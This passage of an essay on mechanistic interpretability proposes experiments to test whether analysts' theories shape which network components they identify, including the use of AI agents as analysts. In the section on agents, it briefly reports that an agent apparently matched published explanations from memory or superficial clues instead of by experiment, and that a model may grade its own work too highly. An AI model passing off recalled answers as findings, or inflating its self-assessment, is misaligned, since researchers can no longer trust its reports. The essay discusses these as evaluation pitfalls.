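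That still allowed the details to differ. But *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) then examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found nearly the same thing in both. It plotted the combined input of all the neurons that worked with one circle, for every pair of numbers. In both networks, the points formed a filled disc, as averaging would produce, whereas adding the angles would have put them on the rim.

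Zhong and colleagues had also measured differences between their networks, such as how much the outputs depended on the distance between the two numbers, and those measurements remain valid. The later team studied groups of neurons at an earlier stage of the computation instead of outputs, so the conclusion changed from two procedures to one partly because the method changed.

Both histories are weak evidence about the effect of theory, because the teams used different tools, usually trained their own networks, and had read the earlier papers. No team gave the same network to analysts who differed only in their theory. Wu and colleagues came closest by scoring two explanations on the same 100 networks, but they compared finished explanations and didn't test which neurons an analyst would have picked out under each theory.

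### Change the theory and nothing else

A designed experiment could use GPT-2 small and the Mary-and-John sentences, with two written analyses:

- **By name:** find the names, discard the repeated one, and output the other.
- **By position:** note whether the giver was named first or second, and output the name in the other position.

The organisers would assign analysts to the two analyses at random. Everyone would get the same network, capacity, kinds of prompt, contrasting inputs, measure of success and limit on the number of experiments, since changing the prompts or the measure alone can change which components analysts identify. Each analyst would return a list of 20 heads, with a role for each. The organisers would then repeat the exercise with new analysts, new random seeds for any automated search, and new samples of sentences.

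These repeats show how much the lists vary when the theory stays the same. Suppose that two lists made under the same analysis share 16 heads on average, while lists made under different analyses share 8. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Dividing the number of shared heads by the number on either list gives

$$\frac{16}{20+20-16}\approx0.67\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{8}{20+20-8}=0.25$$

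Two random lists of 20 from the model's 144 heads would share about 20 × 20 / 144 ≈ 2.8 heads, for an overlap of about 0.08. The overlap between theories is higher, at 0.25, so analysts find some of the same heads under both theories, but changing the theory changes the list much more than repeating the work does. We need the repeats to interpret the 0.25, because if lists made under the same theory also overlapped by only 0.25, the differences would be noise and we would learn little about the effect of theory.

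With five analysts for each theory, 20 pairs share a theory and 25 don't. We can't treat these 45 overlaps as independent measurements, because each analyst appears in nine of them. A better test is to shuffle the theory labels among the analysts and see how often the gap in average overlap between the two kinds of pair is as big as the real one. There are 126 ways to divide ten analysts into two groups of five. If the theory has no effect, the chance that the real division gives a bigger gap than any of the other 125 is 1 in 126, or about 0.8%. With three analysts for each theory there are only ten divisions, so even the clearest possible result would have a 10% chance of occurring when the theory has no effect.

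Random assignment matters because if one laboratory produced all the lists for one theory, the gap could reflect that laboratory's habits. The lists also need to be the same length, because a list of 20 and a list of 40 can't overlap by more than 0.5.

Two theories can differ even when their lists of components overlap almost entirely. In the networks that combine shuffles, almost every neuron had a role under both early theories, so their lists would have been nearly identical. The theories differed on what the neurons did and which ones belonged together. Chughtai and colleagues put 119 neurons that used the same matrices in one group. Stander and colleagues divided such neurons by coset, and found that the output weights of neurons with the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4%, compared with about zero for neurons that tracked different cosets of the same general kind. The organisers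 should therefore also count how often two heads that share a role under one analysis share a role under the other.

### Make the theories predict something

A difference between the analysts' lists of components doesn't show which theory is right, or whether both are. To find out, each analyst would have to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run yet. The most useful experiments are those for which the analysts' predictions differ.

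Suppose the model is processing "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". We replace the signal that controls which name it avoids with the same signal from a sentence that begins "John and Mary" and again has John as the giver. If the signal encodes the name John, the replacement changes nothing and the model still answers "Mary". If it encodes the position of the name to avoid, the replacement marks the first name instead of the second, so the model should now answer "John". The patching experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that position would better predict the result, at least for some heads.

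The combination of overlap and predictions is more informative than either alone:

| Lists of heads | New predictions | What the result favours |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap as much between theories as within them, with matching roles | Both succeed | Discovery: the network determines the components |
| Overlap less between theories | Both succeed, even where the theories seemed to conflict | Plurality: more than one analysis works |
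| Overlap less between theories | Only one succeeds | Error in the theory that fails |
| Any amount of overlap | Both fail | Error in both, or a poor method of finding heads |

A result in the second row would need a follow-up, because both lists might be parts of one larger mechanism. Researchers could check whether an account using both lists predicts more than an account using only one, as the combined account did for shuffles. If it does, the original analyses were incomplete. Plurality would be the better conclusion if combining the lists added nothing and no further experiment could separate them.

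Researchers can also test a theory's predictions about training. Networks like these often memorise their training examples long before they can answer new ones. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers use an explanation of the finished network to look for the same mechanism in copies saved earlier in training. Nanda and colleagues found that their circular mechanism grew gradually before the network suddenly improved on new examples. Chughtai and colleagues then found the same pattern with their matrices, but Stander and colleagues found that the neurons' fit to cosets also improved as the error on new examples fell. The results matched both theories, so this test couldn't decide between them.

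Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, offer a stricter way to score predictions. Their axioms require an explanation to match the network at every step, with at most a small share of errors $\varepsilon$:

1. If we run the explanation from the beginning, its result at each step matches what the network's activity represents there.
2. Each step of the explanation gives the right result when it starts from the network's own activity.
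3. If we replace the network's activity with the explanation's result up to any step, the final answer stays the same.
4. The final answer also stays the same if we replace only one step.

The steps of an explanation also need to be tested in sequence, because small errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps fails on 1% of inputs, the whole explanation could fail on as many as 10%. Palumbo and colleagues point out that Nanda and colleagues had tested the steps of their explanation separately but not in sequence.

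Researchers can estimate $\varepsilon$ by counting failures on a sample of inputs. If they find none in 1,000, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.4%. In the experiment with two theories, the organisers would score each analyst's explanation this way. But the axioms apply to a particular division of the network into steps and a particular distribution of inputs. The organisers would have to fix both in advance, and a division into layers might suit one theory better than the other.

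### Networks with the answer built in

Some analysts should receive a network with random weights without being told that the weights are random. Some methods can find convincing structure in untrained networks, and analysts who share a theory might agree about a random network because they look for the same things. If their lists overlapped by 0.67 there too, the same overlap in the trained network would not be evidence that they had discovered its components.

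Researchers can also build networks whose algorithms they already know. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* describes two tools. Tracr converts a short program into the weights of a transformer, so every step has a known location. These weights are very different from those of a trained network. InterpBench therefore trains networks with more natural weights to respond to interventions as the Tracr version would, and penalises them if parts outside the planned circuit contribute to the answer. The collection used in the paper contains 84 networks for small tasks such as counting and sorting.

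Such networks are deliberately trained in a way that discourages alternative answers, so they can show whether an analyst finds the right answer when there is one, but not that ordinary networks have a single right answer. Tests on them are also biased towards the theory used to build them. For example, an analysis by name will do well on a network trained to discard the repeated name, but we learn nothing about GPT-2 from that success.

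One remedy is to build some networks from each theory and give every network to analysts from both sides. Suppose analysts who hold the name theory find the planted heads in 90% of the networks built from it, but report that their analysis fails in networks built from the position theory. Their theory would then guide their search without determining the result. If they instead reported successful explanations in both kinds of network, we should distrust their success in GPT-2.

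### Could AI agents be the analysts?

The experiment needs many analysts, and explaining even a small network can take people months. AI agents are much cheaper. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.1 study the components of six circuits that human researchers had already explained. An agent proposed several hypotheses about a head, ran patching experiments and revised its ideas, using about 14 tool calls per component. The team analysed every component three times and grouped the results of each analysis five times, which few human teams could do.

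The agents' explanations often matched the published ones. But matching is a poor test if the published explanation is doubtful. For example, researchers had labelled one head in a small Pythia model a "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support that label. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The agents could also match an explanation without finding it by experiment. The model behind them showed signs of having memorised the published findings for at least one task, and it could guess others from superficial clues.

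An agent's memory of published results is a serious problem for an experiment about theory. If we tell an agent to analyse GPT-2 by position but it remembers the Name Mover Heads, it may find them whatever theory we assign. Using newly trained networks would help, as would hiding the name of the task. Networks with planted algorithms would also help, because nobody has published explanations of most of them.

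Repeated runs of one model also aren't independent. If the results of $n$ runs have an average correlation of $r$, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{independent}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

independent runs. With 15 runs and a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two. Using models from several developers would help somewhat, though they have probably all read many of the same papers about interpretability.

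A fixed list of roles can create agreement as well. In the study of 84 networks, agents had to give each component one of five labels: mapper, aggregator, combiner, router or indicator. The researchers withheld the list until the agents had formed and tested their own hypotheses, so it didn't limit what the agents looked for. But two agents with different explanations could still choose the same label. Agents based on four different models chose the right label for 67% to 79% of the components, compared with 44% for always choosing "mapper". Two of those four models also graded all the agents' written descriptions from 0 to 1, and the researchers used the lower grade each time, partly because a model may grade its own work too highly. The average scores were only 0.25 to 0.59, so agents that agreed on a label often made mistakes about what the component did.

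Haklay and colleagues propose testing whether components that an agent describes as doing the same job are interchangeable in the network. This check doesn't depend on human labels, so in the experiment with two theories, the organisers could use it to compare the analysts' groupings even if the analysts used completely different words for them.

Networks that combine shuffles would be a good place to start, because there are three written theories of them, researchers can check every input, and the proofs provide a score that doesn't depend on matching anyone's labels. But the experiment can only compare theories that researchers already have. If someone had run it in 2023 with only the matrix and coset theories, both might have predicted enough to seem equally good. The theory that connected them didn't appear until 2024, and comparing the first two wouldn't have produced it.
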